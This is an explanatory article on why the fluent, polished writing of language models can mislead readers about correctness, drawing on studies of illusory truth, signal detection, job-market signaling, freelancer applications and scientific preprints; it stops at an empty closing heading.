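# Fluency and polish of AI output as a misleading cue of correctness

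## What do fluency and polish mean, and when do they mislead?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write clear, grammatical, well-organised text on almost any subject, even when the content is wrong. Readers tend to take good presentation as a sign of good content. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether people prefer a wrong answer because it is well written, whether they believe it, and whether they find the mistake.

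To build test cases for *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways each, most of them deliberately flawed. They edited answers by hand when GPT-4 didn't produce the flaws they had requested. One question asked for the most effective ways to deal with stress. Writing as an intermediate learner of English, GPT-4 gave reasonable advice about exercise, meditation, sleep, healthy food and talking to other people, but in broken grammar: "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation". Another version, in fluent English, recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

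People then compared answers two at a time, across all 40 questions, and Wu and Aji converted their choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Among online crowd workers, answers with several major factual errors rated 1025 and correct answers in bad grammar rated 1015. By the Elo formula, the wrong answers would take 51% of the points, which is almost even. Among 20 raters with master's degrees, the correct, ungrammatical answers led by 1108 to 892, or about 78% of the points. Inattention may explain some of the crowd's result, since their ratings for all twelve kinds of answer fell between 921 and 1091. But these workers penalized three or so major errors about as much as bad grammar.

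### Fluency in the reader, polish in the text

Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean how easy something feels to read, see, understand or recall, and "disfluency" to mean the opposite. Schwarz et al. (2021) sort the sources of fluency into perceptual ones, such as a legible font or good contrast, and conceptual ones, such as a coherent message or words that often occur together. The same page also feels harder to read to someone who is tired, distracted or new to the subject. Schwarz et al. treat fluency from all these sources as one experience, because the sources have similar effects on judgement. Wänke and Undorf (2024), however, report in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency* that conceptual fluency affected judgements of truth more than perceptual fluency did, while perceptual fluency had the larger effect on judgements of beauty. If they are right, findings about fonts do not fully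 apply to prose.

People who build and test language models use "fluency" for a property of the text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes the instructions for an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's output. The grader must ignore false claims when it scores fluency, since a wrong sentence can read smoothly, and must count a dense scientific abstract as fully fluent if it is grammatical and coherent. A lay reader who struggles through that abstract has a disfluent experience, even though the text counts as fluent. "Polish" is a safer name for the surface quality of the output, however it feels to read.

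Polish has four parts, which usually occur together. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, found all four in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, which they compared with human programmers' answers on the website Stack Overflow. Articulate wording means correct grammar, apt vocabulary and sentences that follow from one another. Confident tone means few hedges. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words than the humans did, and some of its answers included the phrase "this will certainly fix it". Clean formatting means headings, lists and code set apart from prose, and one participant recognised ChatGPT by its "header, body, summary format". The look of completeness comes from length, background, numbered steps and a closing summary, which suggest that the answer covers the whole question.

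Polish can mislead readers even when they don't find the text easy to read. Wording is the aspect of polish most clearly linked to ease of reading. A confident tone may persuade because it suggests that the writer knows the subject, and a long, finished-looking report can look thorough even if it is tedious to read.

### Why wrong answers come out well written

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

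In its main training, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast quantity of human writing. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) points out that this objective rewards coherence and plausibility over truth. Models do learn facts, because predicting well requires many of them. But good grammar appears in nearly every document, while a particular fact may appear in only a few, and nothing in this training makes the prose less fluent when the model lacks the facts.

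The results from Kabir and colleagues fit this account. ChatGPT answered 55% of the most popular questions correctly and 42% of the least popular, presumably because its training text covered the popular topics more often. Yet the share of answers that addressed every part of the question and gave a complete solution was nearly the same (64% and 66%). Of the errors in its code, 48% were in logic and only 2% in syntax, the grammar of a programming language. These error rates are out of date because the model was GPT-3.5, now several generations old, but the study still shows that answers can become less correct without becoming less polished.

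In one of their examples of such an error, a beginner had written a program that stores a number at a position the user chooses, from 0 to 9, and that should quit if the user asks for any other position. It crashed instead. A human programmer found the fault in a few lines. The first test accepted any position that was at least 0 *or* below 10, which is true of every number, so "or" should be "and". ChatGPT blamed the second test, which was correct, and in tidy paragraphs told the beginner to change "or" to "and" there. After that change, the program would quit only for a position both below 0 and at least 10. ChatGPT wrote in its last sentence that this "is not possible", but still presented the change as the fix.

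Developers usually follow a language model's main training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the second model. What the language model learns depends on what the raters prefer, which may not be correctness.

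### When a cue misleads

A cue is a visible feature that people use to judge a hidden one, as a doctor uses a rash to judge an infection. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies to language models, writes a judgement as a weighted sum of cues:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

Here J is the judgement (say, how likely an answer is to be correct), each C is a cue such as grammar or length, and each β is the weight the person gives that cue. An analyst can fit the same cues to the truth instead of the judgement to measure each cue's validity, meaning how well it predicts the truth. A cue misleads when readers give it more weight than its validity warrants.

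A cue can carry some information and still mislead. In an invented example, 60% of all answers are right, and 65% of the well-written ones are, so about a third of well-written answers are still wrong. A reader who sees good prose and becomes 65% sure of the answer has used the cue properly, but one who becomes 90% sure has been misled. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) applies a related standard to the design of cues to trustworthiness, which are warranted only if they reflect the quality they stand for.

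Researchers can measure how valid a cue is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored legal answers for relevancy (how closely an answer addressed the question) and for correctness. Every model stayed well on topic, with relevancy scores between 0.73 and 0.82. Across individual answers, the correlation between relevancy and correctness was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Relevancy is not exactly polish, but it is closely related to how complete an answer looks. The narrow range of the scores also matters, because a feature that nearly all answers share cannot do much to separate the right ones from the wrong.

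People also overweight cues when judging things other than AI text. *Whose Alignment?* cites a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which human judges systematically gave cues the wrong weights. According to Schwarz et al., the feeling of ease can mislead because of where it comes from. Difficulty in reading an argument is good evidence that the argument is unfamiliar if it arises because the reader has never met the argument before, but not if it arises from a bad font. People notice the feeling more readily than its source, a pattern that psychologists have tested at length.

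### Preferring, believing, checking, detecting

Studies of polish measure four outcomes, which discussions of AI text often confuse. Preference is which answer a reader picks or rates higher. Belief is whether the reader thinks the answer is correct. Checking is what the reader does to verify it, such as running the code or looking up a source. Error detection is the share of wrong outputs the reader identifies as wrong.

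Kabir and colleagues measured preference, belief, checking and error detection in 12 programmers, and the results point to different conclusions. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time. The ChatGPT answer was wrong in 77% of those cases, but a high percentage was likely because five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong. The programmers rated the human answers more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2. All 12 checked by running code from at least one answer, yet they failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. The preference figure alone would suggest that the programmers had mostly resisted the polish, while the detection figure alone might suggest that they had not checked.

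The reasons for the gaps are fairly ordinary. Four of the 12 liked ChatGPT's structured and polite language, which is a reasonable thing to like but reveals little about whether they thought the answer was true. A reader can doubt an answer and not check it because the stakes are low or the deadline is close. Checking can also fail to reveal an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code that failed visibly, and sometimes code that passed the available tests but had a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many of them had checked the code, but they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

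People can perform worse with an AI system that they trust and like more. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested a decision aid for questions about food and found that higher trust and preference went with worse performance when the aid was wrong. Higher trust also went with more overreliance, meaning agreeing with or acting on wrong AI output, when participants had to identify the source of carbohydrate in a meal. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) likewise found that what people said about an AI's explanations did not predict how well they made decisions with its help. Neither experiment involved chatbots, but both give good reason not to use satisfaction scores to measure how well people detect errors.

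### Sensitivity and response bias

A reader who flags every answer as wrong catches every error but doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes as a way to think about human monitoring of AI systems, accounts for this with two measures: hits, the share of wrong answers the reader flags, and false alarms, the share of right answers the reader flags.

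From these come two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reader tells wrong outputs from right ones, whatever her general readiness to object. Response bias is that general readiness, and the criterion, c, measures it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes d′ as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the judge, and c as where the judge draws the line between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas are:

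d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. A higher c means the reader needs more evidence before she objects.

Suppose a reader flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones when the text is plain, but 40% and 5% when the same answers are polished. For the plain text, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. The same calculation gives d′ and c for the polished text.

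| Invented reader | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Polished text | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |

Her detection of errors has dropped by 20 percentage points, mostly because she is more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, rather than because polish has made her worse at telling them apart. If her sensitivity had stayed at 1.53 and only her criterion had moved to 0.95, she would flag 43% of the wrong answers, a fall of 17 points. If her criterion had stayed the same and only her sensitivity had dropped to 1.39, she would still flag 57%, a fall of 3 points.

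Plain accuracy would hide this, and can even rise when she misses more errors. If half the answers are wrong, her accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%. If only one in ten is wrong, it rises from 87% to 89.5% because she wrongly rejects fewer of the many right answers, even though she now misses six in ten errors instead of four.

The distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. A warning that made this reader more suspicious would restore most of her hits but also cause more false alarms. It would do little for a reader to whom right and wrong answers look alike, because that reader needs better evidence or more skill. Skill can improve with training. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that training raised d′ by 0.36 with no clear shift in c, so the analysts got better at telling real images from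 generated ones, rather than just calling more images fake. The programmers missed 39% of the wrong answers to Stack Overflow questions, but that figure comes without a false-alarm rate or a comparison with plainer versions of the same answers. It therefore leaves open whether polish made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, made them more willing to accept answers, or had no effect.

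## Why does text that is easy to read feel true?

Psychologists' usual explanation is that readers mistake the ease of reading a statement for a sign that it is true. They tested this idea on trivia and proverbs long before chatbots existed. The evidence is strong when a statement is easy to read because it has been repeated, weak when it is set in clearer type, and in between when it is well phrased.

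### How ease could turn into belief

One of these experiments used the sentence "Osorno is in Chile". A reader who has never heard of Osorno can't check the claim against memory, but she has a vague sense of how much effort the sentence took to read. Psychologists call such feelings about one's own thinking metacognitive experiences.

She feels that the sentence is easy to read but doesn't know why. She may have met the claim before, which has some bearing on whether it is true. But the ease may also come from neat handwriting or, in speech, a familiar accent, which Schwarz and colleagues list among its sources. Because she is thinking about Osorno when the feeling arises, she takes it to be about Osorno, and the claim seems true. Psychologists call this mistake misattribution. Schwarz (2018) argues that judgements of beauty draw on the same feeling, so people are likely to find the same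 thing both beautiful and true, even when something incidental made it easy to process.

Clearer type may fail to make text feel truer. It might not make reading noticeably easier. The reader might also realise that the type is responsible for the ease, or she might not regard ease as a sign of truth.

### Repeated statements

The oldest evidence comes from *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977). In three sessions, two weeks apart, college students rated how true they found 60 plausible but little-known statements about politics, sports and the arts, such as "Basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925" (it was 1936). Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other 40 were new each time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new ones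 stayed level. Repetition raised the ratings of false statements as well as true ones. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

The finding that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones has held up well. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found a medium-sized effect, d = 0.49, where d is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would be rated truer than about 69% of new ones.

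Repetition makes claims seem truer, but only partly because it makes them easier to read. A participant may also remember seeing a claim, forget that she saw it earlier in the same experiment, and treat the memory as a second source that agrees. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, used a statistical model to estimate the effects of recollection and ease, and concluded that both contribute. In *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach found that merely telling people that some statements were repeats made those statements seem truer, even though nobody had gained any practice in reading them.

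### Statements in clearer type

To isolate the effect of ease of reading, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only the colour of statements in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in red or blue, which are easier to see on a white screen than the green, yellow or light blue used for the others. The students judged the moderately visible statements true at about the rate of chance, and the highly visible ones true more often than chance. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement feel easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

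That is a broad conclusion to draw from a small effect. The effect size was d = 0.13, about a quarter of the effect size for repetition. At d = 0.13, the average highly visible statement would rank above only 55% of the others.

A later paper, *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), found that neither the contrast of the text nor a sudden change in it affected how true statements seemed. It followed up a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, who had proposed that readers respond to ease mainly when it surprises them, as when a sharp statement follows several faint ones. Aktepe and Heck ran two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many faint or sharp statements came in a row and had some participants calibrate the colours first.

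Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier, but that ease does not seem to have made the statements more believable. The theory could still be right if the gain in speed was too small for participants to notice. A study could also easily miss an effect of d = 0.13 by chance, although an effect that small would hardly matter to someone reading an AI answer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

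Other ways of making a claim easier to take in have also made it seem truer. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* cites an experiment by Lev-Ari and Keysar in which people rated statements as more truthful when the speech was easy to understand. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) describe a "truthiness" effect, in which a related photo makes a claim seem truer in a quick judgement, although the photo is no evidence for it. Ease may not fully explain these results, because a photo might do more than ease reading, and an accent, which can make speech harder to understand, also tells a listener something about the speaker.

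### Well-phrased statements

Rhyme is closer to what a language model does well, because it is a matter of wording. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected rhyming sayings about human behaviour and wrote two other versions of each, replacing one rhyming word with a synonym each time. "Woes unite foes", for example, became "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". They chose 30 sayings that none of 20 students recognised and whose versions all 20 thought meant the same. Another 60 students then each rated ten sayings that rhymed and 20 that didn't, without seeing two versions of the same saying.

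The students rated the rhyming versions 6.38 for accuracy as a description of human behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 9, and the others 5.15 and 5.33. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh then asked whether sayings that rhyme describe behaviour more accurately than sayings that don't, and all 60 students said no.

The difference of more than a point is substantial, but it is less clear that ease caused it. The students also rated how easily they understood each saying, and rhyme made no difference to those ratings (7.06, against 6.83 and 7.11). Such ratings can miss other kinds of ease, such as how quickly the last word comes to mind. Blohm (2023), in *Rhyme as reason*, looked for these by tracking readers' eyes as they read couplets. Readers found the rhyming couplets more meaningful but did not generally read them faster. Rhyme did change how long they spent on the rhyming words, and this accounted for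 part of its effect on how meaningful they found the couplets. That gives the ease account some support, though less than a general gain in reading speed would have.

There are also more mundane explanations. Some of the substitutes are clumsy, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners" for "Great spenders are bad lenders". Rhyme may also make a saying sound like an old proverb, and a reader could reasonably suppose that old proverbs have survived for a reason.

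Features of phrasing other than rhyme can also affect belief. PsyPost's *Expressions such as all for one, one for all* reports that people judged sayings with a mirrored word order more accurate than paraphrases without it. FORRT's *Less is more?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes studies in which people agreed more with "A is more than B" than with "B is less than A", which states the same fact. The one replication in the entry tested whether ease was the reason, and the atlas lists its outcome as mixed. Across these studies, the evidence that phrasing affects belief is stronger than the evidence that ease is the reason.

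### Why ease would count as a sign of truth

A feeling of ease could just as well suggest that a claim is simple or trite as that it is true. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to connect ease with truth. True claims circulate more than any particular false one, so people meet them more often and find them easier to process. People then come to treat ease as a cue to truth, much as they learn that dark clouds mean rain. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) described this using Brunswik's lens model, with ease as the cue and truth as the hidden feature that people infer from it.

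The account depends on true statements feeling easier to read than false ones. In five experiments with 712 participants, people judged statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. They had probably seen the true statements before, which may be why those felt easier.

If people learned to associate ease with truth, they should be able to unlearn it. Unkelbach trained participants on statements where the easy ones tended to be false, and afterwards they judged easy statements true less often than hard ones. Unkelbach and Stahl also found that people could change their interpretation of ease in this way, and concluded that the feeling of ease arises automatically but its interpretation does not.

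Studies disagree about how far such learning spreads. Unkelbach reported that people who had learned to distrust high colour contrast also came to distrust repeated statements. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* varied contrast and repetition independently and found no such transfer. It also found that people had more trouble learning to distrust repetition than contrast. This may be because a repeated statement gives readers other reasons to believe it, such as a vague memory of hearing it before.

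Some theories give ease a smaller role. Calio, Musch and Nadarevic summarise the referential theory of Unkelbach and Rom (2017), which holds that people judge a statement by how many associations it calls up in memory and how well these fit together. On this theory, repetition makes a statement seem truer by strengthening the links between its parts, and ease may be largely a by-product. *Illusory implications* also discusses an older proposal by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that people believe any idea while they consider it and can reject it only afterwards. This might explain why exposure matters, but not why "Woes unite foes" seems truer than "Woes unite enemies", since a reader considers both.

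### When readers notice the source of the ease

If readers mistake ease of reading for a sign of truth, those who know where the ease comes from should discount it. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested this in a second paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000). They cautioned some participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, and rhyme then did less to make sayings seem true. However, the caution also revealed roughly what the experiment was about, so some participants may have adjusted their ratings to match what they thought the researchers expected.

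Warnings don't always work. In a 1979 experiment, participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones even though researchers had told them that repeated statements were no more likely to be true. A reader can see a rhyme on the page and discount it, but the effect of having read something two weeks ago is harder to discount because she can't tell how much it contributes to how easy the text is to read.

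The broader idea that people use such feelings as information also draws on research into ease of retrieval, which is how easily examples come to mind. In the classic experiment, people asked to recall twelve times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people asked to recall six, supposedly because finding twelve was hard. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results, could explain all 200 significant findings in a 2018 meta-analysis of that research. It adds that the only registered replication is consistent with no effect. This criticism removes some of the support for the general mechanism, but it doesn't apply to the repetition experiments.

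### Whether knowledge protects the reader

Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that ease can make a statement seem truer even to readers who know the correct answer. After repeated exposure to the statement that the short pleated skirt Scots wear is called a sari, participants who could correctly name the skirt still tended to rate the statement as truer.

Fazio and colleagues compared two explanations. In the first, people search their memory and rely on how easy the statement feels only if they find nothing. In the second, people rely on ease if the statement feels easy, and consult their knowledge only if it doesn't. The second explanation fit the ratings better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has reopened the question. People can also show the effect without being convinced. Someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" has rated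 the statement as more true but still thinks it is false.

Even an expert may therefore accept a smooth but false sentence in her own field if nothing in it makes her stop and check it against what she knows.

### From single sentences to AI answers

People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they are in much the same position as a student reading about Osorno. Ease of reading therefore plausibly affects how they judge an isolated claim in an AI answer, such as a date or a dosage given without a source. They may also be unaware of this effect. Sixty students rated the rhyming sayings as more accurate, then denied that rhyme had anything to do with accuracy, so a user's assurance that good prose doesn't sway her is weak evidence that it doesn't.

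Repetition raised truth ratings for true and false statements alike, which looks like a change in response bias rather than a loss of sensitivity. If polish works the same way, it will lead readers to accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones.

Other parts of the theory may not hold for longer text. The students in the repetition and rhyme experiments saw a mix of easy and hard statements, whereas nearly every sentence from a chatbot is easy to read. If readers respond to ease only when it stands out, as Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke proposed, uniformly smooth text might have little effect. An experimenter could test this by giving one group only polished answers and another group only plain ones.

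AI answers also often repeat a claim in the opening, the body and the closing summary, which might produce an illusory truth effect within a single page. But the students in 1977 had two weeks between sessions, while a reader who sees the same claim three times in a minute can tell why it feels familiar and may discount it.

The largest difference is that an AI answer contains arguments. The reader can ask whether the reasons support the conclusion, look up a source or run the code. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh drew on theories of persuasion in which people rely on surface cues when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine a message. If those theories are right, ease of reading should matter less to a reader who can check an answer and cares whether it is right. Under the referential theory, a long answer whose parts all fit together should instead feel more true, because it calls up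 many associations that agree with one another, even if the answer rests on a false premise.

The truth-rating experiments can't settle this, because participants rated how true a sentence seemed and had no way to check it. Psychologists have studied checking and error detection using hard-to-read fonts and trick questions.

Users might also learn to distrust text that is easy to read after enough fluent answers turn out to be wrong. People learned this quickly in the laboratory because experimenters arranged for the easy statements to be false and let people discover this. Chatbot users often never find out which answers were wrong, and most of the fluent answers they get may well be right. Even users who do learn may apply the lesson narrowly, for example by becoming wary of tidy headings while still trusting well-written sentences.

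## Was good writing ever evidence of good work, and is it still?

Trusting good prose is sometimes reasonable. Before language models, a clear, well-organised report took a capable writer hours, and someone who took that much care with the wording had often taken care with the facts too. Economists have a theory of when such a cue works and why it fails. Recent evidence from job applications and scientific papers suggests that writing now reveals much less about the work behind it, although employers may never have learned much from good English alone.

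### Why a signal has to be costly

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. He used "signal" for a visible feature that applicants can change, such as education. Every applicant would like to look able, so a signal separates them only if able people need less money, time or effort to acquire it than the others do.

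Suppose half the applicants do work worth 1 to the employer and half do work worth 2. Education teaches them nothing useful, and each unit of it costs the less able group 1 and the able group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less able applicant who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she skips it and takes 1. An able applicant is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets it. The employer therefore pays each group what its work is worth and has no reason to change the rule. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

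Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable situation in which different kinds of people make different choices and so reveal which kind they are. In a pooling equilibrium, everyone makes the same choice, so it doesn't show which kind of person made it. The terms come from Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's work on insurance. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) explains that work alongside Spence's.

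Pooling can happen in Spence's job market too. If the employer pays 1.5 to people with a certain amount of education and 1 to the rest, everyone will get that education as long as it costs the less able applicants under 0.5. The employer then learns nothing about applicants from their education, but the requirement can last indefinitely because nobody applies without it, so she never sees evidence that she is wrong about people who lack it.

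Good writing could distinguish people who understand a subject from those who don't, if understanding it makes it easier to write well about. A language model removes most of the effort for everyone. Suppose the same happened to education, the signal in Spence's model, and its cost fell to a tenth for both groups. A less able applicant who met the old requirement would be left with 1.85 instead of 0.5, so everyone would meet it, and the employer would pay 2 for work worth 1.5 on average. The employer could separate the groups again by requiring ten times as much education, but can't raise the standard for prose in the same way, because a cover letter can't be more grammatical than one with no errors.

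Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that generative AI has moved polished writing from a separating equilibrium to a pooling one. The theory fits a person who submits a model's text as her own better than it fits a chatbot's answer, since nobody decides how much effort to put into polishing each answer. But readers face much the same problem in both cases, because polish used to be more common in good work than in bad and is now common in both.

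### How sure should polish make a reader?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a cue should change a belief:

odds of being right, given polish = odds of being right beforehand × (share of right work that is polished ÷ share of wrong work that is polished)

In an invented example, 70% of reports are correct, so the odds that a report is correct are 7 to 3 before anyone reads it. In the past, 80% of correct reports and 30% of wrong ones were polished. Multiplying 7/3 by 80/30 gives odds of about 6.2 to 1, so a reader who saw a polished report should have been 86% sure it was correct. Now suppose everyone writes with a language model, and 98% of correct reports and 97% of wrong ones are polished. The multiplier is now 98/97, which is barely above 1, so the reader should stay about 70% sure.

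| 1,000 invented reports | Polished, right | Polished, wrong | Rough, right | Rough, wrong | Share of polished reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before language models | 560 | 90 | 140 | 210 | 86% |
| After | 686 | 291 | 14 | 9 | 70% |

A reader who keeps the old habit is overconfident by about 16 percentage points. The effect on her checking is worse if she checks every rough report and accepts every polished one. Under the old conditions, she would check 350 reports, including 210 of the 300 wrong ones. Under the new conditions, she checks 23, only 9 of them wrong, and accepts the other 291 wrong reports.

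How overconfident this habit makes her also depends on how often the source is right. If 95% of reports were correct, the same habit would make her about 98% sure when she should be 95% sure. More accurate models therefore reduce her overconfidence, even if polish remains just as uninformative. Uninformative polish is also no reason for her to be less than 70% sure in the first example, or less than 95% sure in the second.

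### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether written applications had worked as signals on Freelancer.com, a website where people hire freelancers for short tasks. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They compared applications from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

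They had a language model score all the earlier applications and a large sample of the later ones on nine criteria. Five measured tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. The other four measured qualities that could appear in a letter for any job, including clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and a letter that nearly copied another by the same applicant scored zero for tailoring. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18.

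Before ChatGPT, an application score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as cutting her price by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to favor higher scores. Applicants who spent longer on an application, measured from their first click on the job post, tended to score higher, even though the average time was only a minute and a half. Among those hired, each extra point was associated with about a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating.

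The platform introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. In the last months of the data, applications written with the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for applications from before ChatGPT. Across all applications in those months, the score no longer predicted a five-star job, but the time applicants spent still did, almost as well as before. Careful applicants were apparently still better workers, but employers could no longer recognise them by their letters. Among letters written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

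Employers seem to have adjusted only partway. A score one standard deviation higher was still worth about $15 to them in those last months. In terms of Brunswik's lens model, they gave the cue more weight than its validity warranted. The estimate for five-star jobs in this period rests on only 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Employers may also have valued something that star ratings don't capture, such as an applicant who seems easy to work with.

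These results concern tailoring more than polish. Galdin and Silbert found that even before ChatGPT, employers put no detectable value on the four general criteria taken together. An applicant can perfect one letter and send it to a hundred employers, so flawless English is weak evidence of effort made for any one of them.

Another finding suggests that good English was weak evidence of ability. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton found that help from writing software that didn't use generative AI improved workers' chances of getting hired without making employers less satisfied. If good English had been strong evidence of ability, helping weak writers should have led employers to hire less able workers.

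Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform, so their study is not fully independent. However, they measured tailoring differently, by the keyword overlap between the cover letter and the job post. They analysed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. After the AI tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private contact from an employer) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

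The drop in callbacks appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had hired recently. In Spence's theory, employers correct their beliefs by seeing how their hires turn out, and these employers had more experience to draw on. The drop also affected letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell them apart from the others, so applicants got less credit for tailoring a letter themselves. Employers relied more on reputation instead, as shown by a 22% rise in the link between callbacks and a score based on past reviews. Past reviews are harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have any.

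It is less clear how much harm this did. Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market to simulate hiring if written applications revealed nothing. Simulated employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The observed outcomes changed far less. After ChatGPT, the job completion rate was 99% of its earlier level, and Cui and colleagues found no evidence of a change in overall hiring or completion. Perhaps AI coding tools helped weaker freelancers do better work, which would hide the damage from worse hiring. The simulation may also exaggerate the damage, since it removes the signal completely, while real employers can still exchange messages with applicants.

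*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in hiring and start-up investing. When applicants and founders had access to ChatGPT, employers and investors screened them 4% to 9% less accurately overall, but screened those from non-English-speaking countries more accurately. Poor English had presumably hidden how able some of these people were, so removing it made the rest of what they wrote more informative. Judging them by the quality of their prose had therefore led to errors even when good prose was hard to produce.

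### Complex writing in scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar change in science. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers shared online, usually before peer review) posted to three large archives between January 2018 and June 2024. To identify papers whose authors had used a language model, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those earlier abstracts.

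They measured how complex the writing was by reversing a standard readability score, so that longer sentences and words counted as more complex. For preprints from 2023 or later, their stand-in for merit was whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in all three archives among papers with no sign of language model use, but with a lower chance among papers written with a model's help, which were more complex on average. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in the scores reviewers gave to 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

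Since complex writing is harder to read, this result concerns the look of expertise rather than ease of reading.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-generated language often disguises weak research, but say they haven't identified cause and effect. Authors who leave a model's dense prose unedited may also be careless in their research. Authors who edit heavily probably escape detection and are counted as writing without a model, which would make that group look better. Which explanation is right matters little to an editor choosing which papers to take seriously, because dense prose is a poor guide to merit under all of them.

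A more important possibility is that reviewers distrust text that looks machine-written and have rejected some good papers because of their style. Publication would then be a biased measure of merit, and the reversal would partly reflect reviewers' tastes. A measure that doesn't depend on reviewers, such as whether other researchers can reproduce the results, could help settle this.

Editors also have more papers to judge. Researchers who began using language models posted 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the archive, than similar researchers who didn't. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that busy editors may fall back on the authors' reputations and institutions, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to past reviews.

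### What could still give a wrong answer away

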